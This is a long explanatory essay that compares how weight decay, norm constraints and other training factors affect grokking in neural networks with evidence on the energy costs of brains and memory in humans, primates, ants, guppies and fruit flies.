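In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that the norm matters mainly through the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the parameters. For optimizers such as AdamW, this is roughly the step size divided by the norm. On this view, weight decay helps because it shrinks the parameters, so an update of a given size changes them proportionally more.

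Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of an addition table for up to a million steps, with many combinations of step size and λ. When the norm was free to change, only networks with strong weight decay generalized consistently. When they periodically rescaled the parameters to their starting norm, the networks generalized quickly and consistently without strong weight decay. In another experiment with a fixed norm, they trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps with updates too small for grokking. Raising the step size to 0.01 then triggered grokking, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

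Truong, Doan and colleagues replied that the norm has a larger effect than the step size. In their experiment, the norm changed the time to generalize by a factor of about 19, and the step size changed it by a factor of about 2. In their table, a network held at 1.15 times the natural norm with a step size of 0.008 took 8,007 steps to generalize, while one held at the natural norm with a step size of 0.001 took 4,077. The first network's effective learning rate was about seven times the second's, so it should have generalized much sooner if only the effective learning rate mattered.

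So the norm must do something in these networks besides scale the updates. Lyle and colleagues would not have seen this effect, because they held the norm at a single value. Their main point about updates still holds, since the larger step size shortened the wait at every norm in the table. The effective learning rate is also an exact description only when rescaling the parameters leaves the network's output unchanged, and in Truong and colleagues' network rescaling changes the logits.

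### Layer normalization

Many networks use layer normalization, which rescales the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to a standard size. If the weights before it double, the activations double too, and the normalization cancels the doubling. The norm of those weights can therefore change a great deal without affecting the network's answers.

When Truong and colleagues trained a small transformer with layer normalization, the total norm of its weights when it generalized varied widely. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last normalization and sets the size of the logits, was nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed generalization by a factor of two at most. Without layer normalization, the norm had a much larger effect. The delay before generalization rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm to 73,966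 steps at 1.15 times.

When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their network, the versions with a fixed norm failed to generalize at all. The normalization made the inputs to the attention mechanism so large that attention became too concentrated and hard to adjust. The networks generalized again when the researchers applied weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) fixed the length of the activations instead of the parameters. In four settings with weight decay, successful runs took 8 to 37 times as long on average without this constraint. But the constraint never produced grokking in runs that had neither weight decay nor a fixed length for the final layer's weights. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* used a similar design and found that removing weight decay made little difference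 at the lower of two step sizes.

A network with layer normalization can reduce its parameter norm by rescaling some of its weights, without changing its answers. The comparison with brains fails here because no comparable adjustment would let an animal halve its brain's energy use and keep all its abilities.

### From norm to logits

In a follow-up study, Truong investigated how a high norm slows a network down. The clamp had changed both the norm and the size of the logits, because multiplying all the weights also enlarges the logits. To separate the two effects, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature is not a parameter of the network, so it does not count toward the norm.

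For addition modulo 59, raising the norm by 15% lengthened the median time to generalize from 3,675 steps to 12,600. With the norm still raised, a temperature of 1.7 reduced the median to 3,450 steps. Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the added delay at modulo 59 and 89% at modulo 97. The temperature hardly changed how long the networks took to memorize.

When the logits are large, the loss on each training sum and its gradient are already close to zero, so training changes the network very little. With squared error, the targets fix the size of the outputs. A 15% higher norm still slowed generalization in that case, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 with the usual loss. Truong does not identify the cause of the remaining slowdown.

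An additional training signal can also speed up generalization, even when the norm rises. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes networks trained with a signal that reflected the true structure of the task. Their norm rose from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet the fastest of them generalized 2.75 times as fast as its control. None of 15 ordinary networks generalized when forced through the same sequence of norms without the signal.

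### A fixed norm as an energy budget

Physiologists also use clamps, for example to test whether a fall in blood sugar causes some response. They hold blood sugar steady and see whether the response still occurs. By the same reasoning, a biologist would infer from Truong and colleagues' experiments that a network can switch from memorizing to generalizing without reducing its norm, although the norm's level strongly affects how long the switch takes.

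Efficiency can still matter when a clamp fixes the weight norm, because a more efficient circuit produces larger logits at the same norm. In Varma and colleagues' two-circuit model, if the squared norm is held at 36, the best mix gives the generalizing circuit a weight of 8 and the memorizing circuit a weight of 1. The right answer then gets a logit of 9 on training sums, compared with at most 3.7 from the memorizing circuit alone. With 113 possible answers, the training loss is 0.014 for the mix and 1.3 for memorization alone, so fitting the training data favors generalizing even without a penalty on the norm.

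The same calculation suggests why a high norm slows the change. If the clamp holds the norm at twice that level, the memorizing circuit alone reaches a logit of 8.6 and a loss of 0.02. Generalizing can then lower the loss by at most 0.02. This agrees with Truong's finding that a high norm acts mostly through large logits. The model is far simpler than the clamped networks, and nobody has measured the efficiency of the separate circuits in those networks.

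In the clamped networks, λ has almost no effect, because weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the clamp scales them back up. The fixed norm is closer to González-Forero's brain model than ordinary weight decay is, because a limited total has to support whatever the network does. However, an animal can enlarge its energy budget by finding more food, while the clamped norm can't grow.

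These experiments also come closer than the original ones to the "intelligence from starvation" that Liu, Kitouni and colleagues had in mind. Networks generalized sooner under a tighter limit on the norm, but at modulo 31 too tight a limit kept them from generalizing in the time allowed.

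## Networks that grok without a norm penalty

The clamped networks generalized without lowering their norm, but the clamp still limited it. Other networks grok with neither a penalty nor a limit on the norm, and in many of them it rises throughout training. Something other than a norm penalty must favor the general rule in these networks, or at least help them learn it.

### From fixed features to learned ones

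In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the sums modulo 23. They used plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked while its parameter norm increased, and the same happened with most other moduli.

Their explanation starts from lazy training, an early phase that Lyu and colleagues also describe. In this phase, tiny parameter changes fit the training data but barely change the network's features. Test performance improves only when the features change.

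Kumar and colleagues worked this out on a simpler task, learning the square of a particular weighted sum of the inputs. Each neuron outputs its own weighted sum plus a small multiple of that sum's square. At the start, the linear part is much easier to adjust, so the network uses it to fit the training examples. This fails on new examples, because reversing the sign of every input reverses a linear function but leaves a square unchanged. The test error therefore rises at first. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons' weights begin to align with those in the target sum, the linear part fades and the test error falls. With 50 training examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test errors fell together.

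Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because smaller parameter changes are then enough to fit the data. When Kumar and colleagues varied this constant in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, they could lengthen or remove the delay without changing the starting norm. Raising λ from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and a larger output constant brought it back. They suggest that weight decay helps because it shrinks every parameter regardless of its function, which upsets the balance that keeps the features fixed. If so, weight decay could help even if the general rule did not have a lower norm.

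The account has gaps. Kumar and colleagues concede that the transformer left the lazy phase quickly and still grokked. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes that experiments support the change from fixed to learned features but that it has not been rigorously proved. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the features separately from the final layer, which turns features into answers. On modular addition and two other standard tasks, the features improved gradually long before test accuracy rose, while the final layer adapted to the training examples much faster. This evidence suggests that the early features change slowly rather than staying fixed.

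Kumar and colleagues also present the rising norm as evidence against circuit efficiency, since their generalizing solution had a higher norm than the memorizing solution before it. But Varma and colleagues compared the norms that separate circuits need to produce equal logits after long training with weight decay. Without weight decay, nothing removes the random parameters a network starts with, and in lazy training these make up most of the norm. The result shows that the norm does not have to fall for a network to grok, and that a lower norm was not why these networks generalized. It does not show which circuit needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits.

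### Generalizing because it fits better

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking without weight decay occurs in classification but cannot occur in regression, where a network has to match numerical targets. With squared error, a perfect fit leaves no gradient, so a network that has fully memorized its data stops changing. Kumar and colleagues' network seems to have grokked anyway because its early fit was only approximate, and the remaining training error kept changing its features.

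Gning and Dohmatob give an exact version in their model of one reliable feature, of strength ε, among many noise features. Only the reliable feature can supply the share q of the labels that the noise leaves unexplained, about 0.1 in the runs with 360 noise features. Without weight decay, once the noise features have settled, the reliable feature's share of the answer, θ, grows at approximately the rate

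growth of θ = 2εq × θ × (1 − θ)

While θ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its size. Growing by a factor of 2.7 takes about 500 units of training time with ε = 0.01 and about 50 with ε = 0.1. The noise features settle much sooner and already give high training accuracy, so generalization comes late even without a norm penalty. With 395 noise features and a very weak signal, weight decay only did harm, since the model reached 95% test accuracy at λ = 0 but never did at λ = 0.00001.

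If there are more noise features than examples, the noise fits every label and q is zero. The reliable feature then stops growing, and test accuracy stays near chance. This is a true tie in training performance, and without a penalty nothing in the model breaks it. (Weight decay would break it in favor of the noise.)

In both models, the general solution takes over because it lowers the training error. Similarly, even if energy costs play no part, an ability can spread in evolution because it brings in more food, but spread slowly because its earliest forms help very little.

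### Rising norms on other data

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, reports grokking on real-world datasets at norms outside the range expected if grokking depended on a critical norm. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports that Golechha's networks had no weight decay and that their norms rose. It also repeats the result on images of handwritten digits, where test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and fell to about 50% by 10 million, although training accuracy was still perfect. Adding weight decay made this late drop smaller, so weight decay may help a network keep a general solution even when it isn't needed to find one.

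The digit experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Chou and colleagues concluded that the grokking delay on the small digit dataset from *Omnigrok* is an artifact of the unusual training setup, which first damages the features and then lets them recover.

Singh and colleagues taught networks modular addition and subtraction by having them imitate one that had already grokked, and the norm also rose throughout training. When they trained the same kind of network on the answers alone, with 30% of the table and no weight decay, it did not grok either task within 15,000 steps. A network can therefore generalize while its norm rises, but this case does not show that it would learn the rule without a grokked network to imitate.

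Some evidence suggests that grokking does require a norm penalty. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a network with standard starting parameters and no weight decay did not grok. Manir and Rupa, who attribute grokking to a norm threshold, found that five networks of equal width, trained with weight decay, had similar norms when they generalized, with a spread of about 15% around the average. But weight decay was shrinking all of these networks, so their similar norms do not show that a network without weight decay would have to reach the same norm to generalize.

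### When rounding errors stop learning

Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularization, but Power and colleagues' division network did. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that has little to do with how much weight norm circuits need.

Prieto and colleagues found that once a network gets every training problem right, most of its gradient soon goes into scaling up the logits, which lowers the loss but changes none of the answers. The logits grow until the computer can no longer calculate the loss accurately. The usual formula for probabilities adds up the exponentials of all the logits, and in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right answer's logit is about 16 higher than every other, the wrong answers' exponentials can be too small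 to change the total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and training on that problem no longer pushes up the right answer's logit.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, rounding errors appeared before test accuracy improved. With more of the table, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the errors appeared. More precise arithmetic delayed the errors and let accuracy rise further, while less precise arithmetic made them appear sooner. When the researchers manually set the gradients for the right answers to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way.

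This would reconcile the two earlier results. Power and colleagues trained on half of the division table, while Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the addition table, where the errors should come sooner. The tasks and networks also differed, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the results differed.

Prieto and colleagues also replaced the exponential in the probability formula with a function that grows linearly for positive logits. If one answer has a logit of 10 and the other 112 have logits of 0, its probability is 99.5% under the usual formula but only 9% under the new one. With this change, networks grokked on standard tasks without any regularization, while their norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, and networks generalized quickly, without a long period of memorization first.

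Weight decay may therefore help by keeping the logits small enough for learning to continue. Singh and colleagues see its role the same way, and Truong, using temperature experiments, also traced most of the delay at high norms to large logits. Truong found that rounding errors sped up generalization in clamped networks, however, so these errors don't always have the effect that Prieto and colleagues describe. In an animal, the counterpart of keeping logits small would be a mechanism that keeps nerve cells responsive, not the energy needed to maintain them.

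Rounding does not explain every effect of weight decay. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the rule loses it when most of its training sums are removed. Keeping the logits small would let the network keep learning, but does not explain why it should replace the rule with a lookup table.

### Penalties on other properties

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on 40% of the sums modulo 97 using two penalties other than weight decay. One was on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which favors solutions with few nonzero weights. The other favored weight matrices of low rank, which are built from few patterns. Both produced grokking, and weakening either one lengthened the delay, as with weight decay. Under the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose. None of Nanda and colleagues' transformers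 had grokked with that penalty, so its effect also depends on the network.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and one training example that requires a + 2b = 2. Three of the infinitely many solutions are:

| a | b | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A small penalty on squares selects the second solution, and a small penalty on absolute values selects the first. If the true rule ignores the first input, only the absolute-value penalty selects that rule.

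Notsawo and colleagues studied the same problem with 100 unknown numbers, only 5 of them nonzero. The training data were 30 measurements, each a known weighted sum of the 100 numbers. Thirty measurements alone cannot determine 100 unknowns, so infinitely many lists of numbers fit the data perfectly. With a small absolute-value penalty, gradient descent first found a list that fitted the measurements but was wrong. Much later, after the penalty had driven the numbers that should be zero to zero, the model recovered the true list.

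Weight decay cannot do this at any strength. It leads to the list with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the values over nearly all 100 positions. If the measurements are random, that list captures on average 30% of the squared length of the true list, so the error is about 84% of the true list's length. With large starting values, the error drops abruptly late in training, much as in grokking, but training still ends at the wrong list. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

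The same dependence appeared in a 10 × 10 table built from two patterns, with 70 of its 100 entries known. A penalty on rank recovered the missing entries after a delay. A penalty on absolute values did so only if nearly all the table's entries were zero.

A penalty thus favors the general solution only if it penalizes something that solution needs little of. For weight decay, this can depend on how the model is written. Each of the 100 numbers could instead be written as the product of two parameters, like the reliable feature's weight in Gning and Dohmatob's model. This would not change which lists the model could represent, but weight decay on the parameters would act as an absolute-value penalty on the products and favor the short list. A brain's energy use does not depend on such choices of notation.

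### The learning rule

Even with weight decay, some ways of training never produce generalization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60% of the sums modulo 31 with many different learning rules. Each rule paired a method for working out how each neuron should change with a method for turning that signal into updates. Ordinary gradient-based training grokked with nearly every update method they tried. So did deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the network's output toward the target and each layer learns from the correction. Two versions of feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random connections, fitted the training sums but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. A rule that used only the sign of each gradient also failed to grok.

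Sager and colleagues interpret this as support for the weight-decay account. Some combinations of parameters have no effect on the training answers, so the loss gradient does not maintain them and weight decay can shrink them toward zero. A learning signal that is not a true gradient may keep updating these combinations and prevent them from shrinking. At the end of training, their norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 under the rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 under those that only memorized. Among runs with the same rule, however, this norm did not predict which would generalize, so it may accompany the difference between rules without causing it.

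Networks trained with one method, Nero, generalized without weight decay. But Nero limits the size of the weights by constraining them directly, so this result doesn't clearly show that networks can generalize without such a limit.

The rule also affected how many neurons the solution used. Standard training spread the trigonometric method over the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, this rose to about 254, while the parameter norm changed by only a few percent. In a brain, using two thirds more neurons would probably take noticeably more energy, but the weight decay penalty hardly differs between the two networks.

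### Implicit bias as a second pressure

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They accept that grokking without weight decay makes the explanation incomplete, but they don't think it makes it wrong. They speculate that at least one other effect, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favors the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of that effect and weight decay. Grokking would then take longer as λ falls but would still occur at zero.

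Theory describes this second effect precisely for some classifiers whose output scales as a fixed power of their parameters and that can get every training example right. Without a penalty, the parameters grow for as long as training continues, but their proportions slowly approach a solution that gives the right answers a large lead relative to its norm, at least compared with similar solutions. Circuit efficiency measures something close to this. Training can therefore favor efficient circuits in such a network even as the norm rises, though rounding errors could stop training before this preference has much effect.

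If the two pressures simply add, the time to generalize should be proportional to 1/(a + bλ), where a is the strength of the implicit pressure and b converts λ into the same units. Raising λ tenfold could shorten that time by a factor of ten at most. Kataria's networks are within this limit, with a factor of about 4.4. Truong and colleagues' one-layer transformers exceed it, since their exponent of −1.26 implies a factor of about 18. Other stages of training also take time, so the transformer result counts against simple addition but does not rule out a second pressure.

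A better test would be to repeat the ungrokking experiment at λ = 0, with enough numerical precision to keep the gradients from rounding to zero. If implicit bias works like a weak penalty, a network that has learned the rule should still lose it when trained further on a small enough dataset, but more slowly.

The reply does not cover every counterexample. Kumar and colleagues trained their networks with squared error, which does not make the parameters grow without limit, so the theory of growing classifiers does not apply. Leftover training error is enough to explain the change in those networks. Implicit bias also does not always favor the general solution. Notsawo and colleagues needed an explicit penalty to recover the list of 100 numbers with a simple linear model, but a deeper version, in which several layers of parameters multiply together, recovered the list without one.

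If "at least one other effect" can be anything that favors generalization, no case of grokking without weight decay could count against the theory. Varma and colleagues also make a firmer, narrower claim, that efficiency is part of the explanation when weight decay is present. The ungrokking results directly support that claim, and none of the counterexamples refutes it.

### A preference without a price

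Musat's two-weight network shows how training can favor a low-norm solution without a norm penalty. With λ at zero, the network reaches (0, 2) and stays there if it starts from (−1, 1), but if it starts from (0, 0), it goes straight to (1, 1), the solution with the lowest norm. *To Grok Grokking* describes the same pattern in linear regression, where training from zero without weight decay leads to the solution that training with a small λ reaches after a long delay. In these models, weight decay removes what is left of the initial weights, so a network that starts at zero doesn't need it to reach the low-norm solution.

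It would be a stretch to call this preference a cost. Weight decay trades a slightly worse fit for a lower norm, but at λ = 0 the loss has no term that would make this trade worthwhile. There is also no coefficient that could be raised to strengthen the preference, although the starting parameters and the architecture can change which solution training reaches. Once training has reached a solution, there is no ongoing penalty, whereas a brain uses energy for as long as the animal lives.

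A closer biological counterpart is developmental bias, the tendency of mutation and development to produce some variants more often than others. If two kinds of brain served an animal equally well and used the same energy, the one that arose more often could still become more common, and energy use would not explain its success.

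## Animal studies of what larger brains and memories cost

Researchers can test the effect of weight decay by setting λ to zero and training the same network again, but they can't remove a brain's need for energy. To find out whether energy use has held back brain evolution, biologists instead compare species, breed animals for larger or smaller brains, and measure what happens to animals that have just learned something.

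### A larger brain for a smaller gut

A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet the two species seemed to use about the same amount of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis in 1995 to explain this. They argued that the energy for the larger brain must have come from another organ, and suggested the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is unusually small in humans. With better food, a smaller gut would have been enough. In its general form, the hypothesis holds that large brains can evolve only if other organs that use a lot of energy shrink to compensate.

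Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested whether mammals with larger brains have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. They found no such tendency in 100 species, including 23 primates, after allowing for differences in fat-free body mass. Pruimboom, Raison and Muskiet (2015), in *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress*, regard this finding as a refutation of the proposed trade-off.

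Larger-brained mammals tended to have less body fat. Fat and brains may be alternative ways to survive a food shortage, one by storing energy and the other by finding food that is hard to get. But fat uses little energy, so this isn't the trade-off Aiello and Wheeler proposed between two organs that use a lot of energy. Humans also don't fit the pattern. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016) reports that humans have a higher percentage of body fat than any of the other great apes.

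### What correlations between species can hide

Brain tissue may still take energy from other organs despite the missing correlation. Suppose one species divides 30 units of energy into 10 for its brain and 20 for its gut, while another divides 60 units into 20 and 40. In both species, any energy the brain uses is unavailable to the gut, but the species with the larger brain also has the larger gut. Correcting for body mass removes only part of this problem, because species of the same size can differ in how much energy they obtain.

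Gut and brain size can also be correlated without a trade-off between them. A species that switches to richer food might need a smaller gut to digest it and a larger brain to find it. Its gut would then shrink and its brain would grow without the energy saved on the gut going to the brain.

Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, tried to deal with such problems in a study of 70 healthy young women of South Asian ancestry. They scanned each woman's brain, heart, liver, kidneys and spleen, and measured her muscle and fat. They combined several measurements to estimate the energy and nutrients the body had put into an organ, which is not the same as the organ's size. They then used instrumental variables, a statistical method intended to separate the brain's effect on other tissues from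 the reverse effect and from unmeasured causes of both.

The estimated effect of the brain was −0.41 on lean tissue (95% interval −1.13 to 0.23) and −0.56 on fat (−2.46 to 2.28). Both estimates are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no trade-off. The study left out the gut because it moves too much to scan clearly. Even a precise result would not have shown whether the trade-off was inherited or arose as each woman grew up.

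The expensive-brain hypothesis allows for more ways to support a larger brain. A species can obtain more energy or use less for other functions, such as digestion, growth and reproduction, as van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Unavoidable food shortages matter most, because a starving animal cannot reduce the energy supply to its brain as it can to other organs. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if intelligence is useful almost everywhere, most of the variation in relative brain size among primates may come from differences in how well species can avoid these burdens. This would explain why a gut trade-off appears in some animals and not in others. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because researchers who fail to find one trade-off can always look for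 others.

### Ants with cheap and expensive brains

Most comparisons between species use brain size as a stand-in for energy use. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) measured energy use itself. They removed the brains of workers from 11 species, placed the brains in a nutrient solution and recorded how fast the brains consumed oxygen.

Workers of *Pogonomyrmex rugosus* had the largest brains, at 0.229 mg, about twice the 0.114 mg of *P. occidentalis*. But the larger brain used slightly less power, 1.64 microwatts compared with 1.76, so a milligram of brain used about 7 microwatts in *P. rugosus* and 15 in *P. occidentalis*. The brain's share of the resting ant's energy use ranged from 6% in *P. rugosus* to 38% in one of the small-bodied species.

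Workers of all these species gather seeds, defend food and maintain a nest, so comparing their brains is like comparing the efficiency of two circuits. The analogy is imperfect because Perl and colleagues did not measure how well the ants did these jobs, and a brain that uses less energy might also do less.

The brains of species on more recent branches of the family tree used less energy per gram, which Perl and colleagues interpret as selection for lower energy use. Body size could also explain the pattern, because the species with the largest workers are on those branches and larger animals often use less energy per gram of tissue. Alternatively, small ants may have evolved unusually active brains to keep up with larger competitors. The sample covers only about a third of the North American species in the genus, and removing a brain cuts its nerves, although the oxygen readings were usually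 stable.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Breeding experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing species, because the researchers decide which animals get larger brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes such an experiment with guppies. Weighing a brain meant killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair breed first, then weighed the parents' brains and continued with the offspring of pairs whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. They bred one large-brained and one small-brained line from each of three separate stocks of 75 pairs, which makes it less likely that a difference between the two types arose by chance.

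After two generations, the large-brained lines had 9% larger brains but the same adult body size. Guts were 8% smaller in large-brained females and 20% smaller in large-brained males, a trade-off that Navarrete and colleagues had not found across mammals. Large-brained guppies also had fewer offspring. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello welcomed the idea of similar experiments on mammals but was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies".

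The benefits are less consistent. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, and in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended this as a benefit of brain size against criticism from Healy and Rowe. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test of 96 seventh-generation females in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size did not predict how these fish learned, although by the fifth generation the lines already differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons.

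A fish with a larger brain and a smaller gut needs to make up the energy, for example by eating more or digesting food more efficiently. In the 2015 experiments, Kotrschal and colleagues found no significant difference in either between large-brained and small-brained fish, but the tests could easily have missed one. Large-brained females ate about 47 pellets per feeding and small-brained females about 37, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the difference was real. The digestion result is based on only 12 measurements.

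The effect on growth was clearer. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks and were significantly smaller in week 6. Males showed no such difference, and in females it had disappeared by the age of two years. The young fish were fed enough for about 60% of the fastest possible growth, so they had little chance to make up the energy by eating more. Even temporary slow growth could be dangerous in the wild, because a young guppy's survival depends heavily on its size.

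Kotrschal and colleagues had not yet measured the metabolic rates of the two types of fish. Genes that enlarge the brain might shrink the gut for reasons unrelated to energy. The researchers also chose which fish bred, so the experiment shows that larger brains can bring handicaps, but not that natural selection has acted on those handicaps in wild guppies.

If energy links the size of the brain to the size of the gut, the two organs compete even though they do different jobs. Weight decay alone doesn't make circuits with different jobs compete. Memorizing and generalizing circuits compete because both produce the right answer on the training data. Once one of them gives that answer a large logit, training does less to maintain the other. A circuit for an unrelated task would not have to shrink unless something like a clamp fixed the total weight norm.

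### A memory that shortens a fly's life

In fruit flies, researchers can study the demands of learning separately from the energy that brain tissue uses all the time. A fly learns to avoid an odor paired with a shock. When it rests between training sessions, it forms long-term memory, which requires its cells to make new proteins. Without rests, it forms anesthesia-resistant memory, which needs no new proteins and fades within about four days.

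Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, found that flies that had just formed long-term memory were less able to survive extreme stress. According to Alzforum, a research news site, the stress was a lack of food and water. Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, give the survival times of females as 22 hours with the memory and 26 hours without it. Anesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect on survival. Mery and Kawecki suggest that this difference may help explain why both kinds of memory have persisted in evolution.

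The two kinds of memory give similar results soon after training but take different amounts of energy, like a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that fit the same training sums. However, the memory that takes less energy performs worse in the long run. Forming the memory also shortened the flies' lives, but the experiments did not measure the energy needed to keep it, which would be closer to what weight decay penalizes.

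### Hungry flies do without

In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, Plaçais and Preat starved flies for 21 hours before spaced training and for 24 hours after it. The flies still remembered the odor the next day, but they relied on anesthesia-resistant memory, which uses less energy. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened the memory of fed flies and had no effect on starved ones. A drug that affects only anesthesia-resistant memory did the opposite.

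Two pairs of dopamine-releasing neurons control the switch. After spaced training, their activity rose and fell in large, regular waves in fed flies but not in starved ones. Plaçais and Preat put a heat-sensitive channel in these neurons and one neighboring pair, so that warming a fly activated them. Starved flies warmed for a minute after each training session did form long-term memories, but then survived about 30% less time without food and water. Activating the neurons without training had no effect on survival. It also had no significant effect when the odor and the shock came separately and the flies learned nothing. This is unusually direct evidence that forming a memory can shorten an animal's life.

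Starved flies still form long-term memories of odors that lead to sugar, probably because the meal provides far more energy than forming the memory uses. This selective response is compatible with van Schaik and colleagues' point that a starving animal keeps its brain supplied, since existing tissue may need energy constantly while some new learning can be postponed.

Weight decay does almost the opposite, because it lets a network keep learning while shrinking weights that the training data no longer support. A fly's response also depends on how much energy it has left and on what there is to learn, whereas a fixed λ doesn't change with either.

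### Energy per memory

Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023), in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, used the survival results to estimate how much energy a memory takes. A fly uses about 7 microwatts, and forming long-term memory shortened survival by about 4.5 hours:

7 microwatts × 4.5 hours ≈ 110 millijoules

That is nearly a fifth of what the fly uses in a day. Feeding provides a separate estimate. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, found that after spaced training, flies consumed twice as much sugar solution as controls for about four hours. Girard and colleagues estimated that the extra sugar contained 42 millijoules, about 20 of which the fly could use. They guessed that the association between odor and shock takes about 10 bits to store, and arrived at roughly 10 millijoules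 per bit. A solid-state drive uses about a ten-millionth of that energy to store a bit.

Both estimates are uncertain. The standard deviation of the sugar figure is 160 millijoules, nearly four times the figure. More recent work also casts doubt on whether the extra sugar simply replaces energy the fly has used. Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, found that spaced training makes sugar-sensing neurons in a well-fed fly behave as if it were fasting, a state that ESPCI Paris' *When learning makes the Brain Hungry* calls "false hunger". The fly then eats sugar, which activates these neurons and causes the release of a hormone that consolidates the memory. The sugar is therefore partly a signal, so its energy content need not match the energy the memory requires.

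The survival estimate assumes that the flies died when their energy ran out, but they also had no water, so dehydration may have killed some of them. Known chemical changes at synapses, the connections between neurons, account for only a tiny part of the estimated energy.

Other measurements support a real increase in energy use. Plaçais and colleagues saw it in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory center, but not in the two other brain structures they examined. When they genetically raised energy use in the mushroom body, flies formed long-term memory after two training sessions instead of the usual five. Energy use here helps to trigger learning as well as fuel it. Jiang and colleagues know of no experiment that shows whether the energy needed grows with the amount of synaptic change or is the same for every learning event. Without one, nobody can say whether a squared penalty, or any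 other simple penalty on parameters, matches how energy use depends on synaptic change.

If forming a long-term memory takes roughly 110 millijoules, natural selection could act on that energy use. A fly that lives for 50 days at 7 microwatts uses about 30 joules, so one long-term memory takes about 0.4% of its lifetime energy. By the rule that Ilker and Hinczewski tested, this is well above the 0.01% or so at which selection can act on vertebrates.

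Breeding experiments also suggest a trade-off between learning and lifespan, though energy use may not be the cause. In *Learning ability and longevity*, flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives, and flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. The better learners were no worse at surviving desiccation, so their shorter lives may have a different cause from the early deaths in Mery and Kawecki's experiment.

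### Eating more

An animal can also support a larger brain by taking in more energy, and human ancestors may have done so. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* reports that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, after allowing for body size and physical activity, largely because of a higher resting metabolism. A human brain that uses 49 milliliters of oxygen a minute needs about 340 kilocalories a day. If a brain one third the size uses one third as much, the difference is about 230 kilocalories. The extra 400 kilocalories would be enough to supply that difference even if the gut had not shrunk. This weakens Aiello and Wheeler's starting argument, although a smaller gut may still have contributed.

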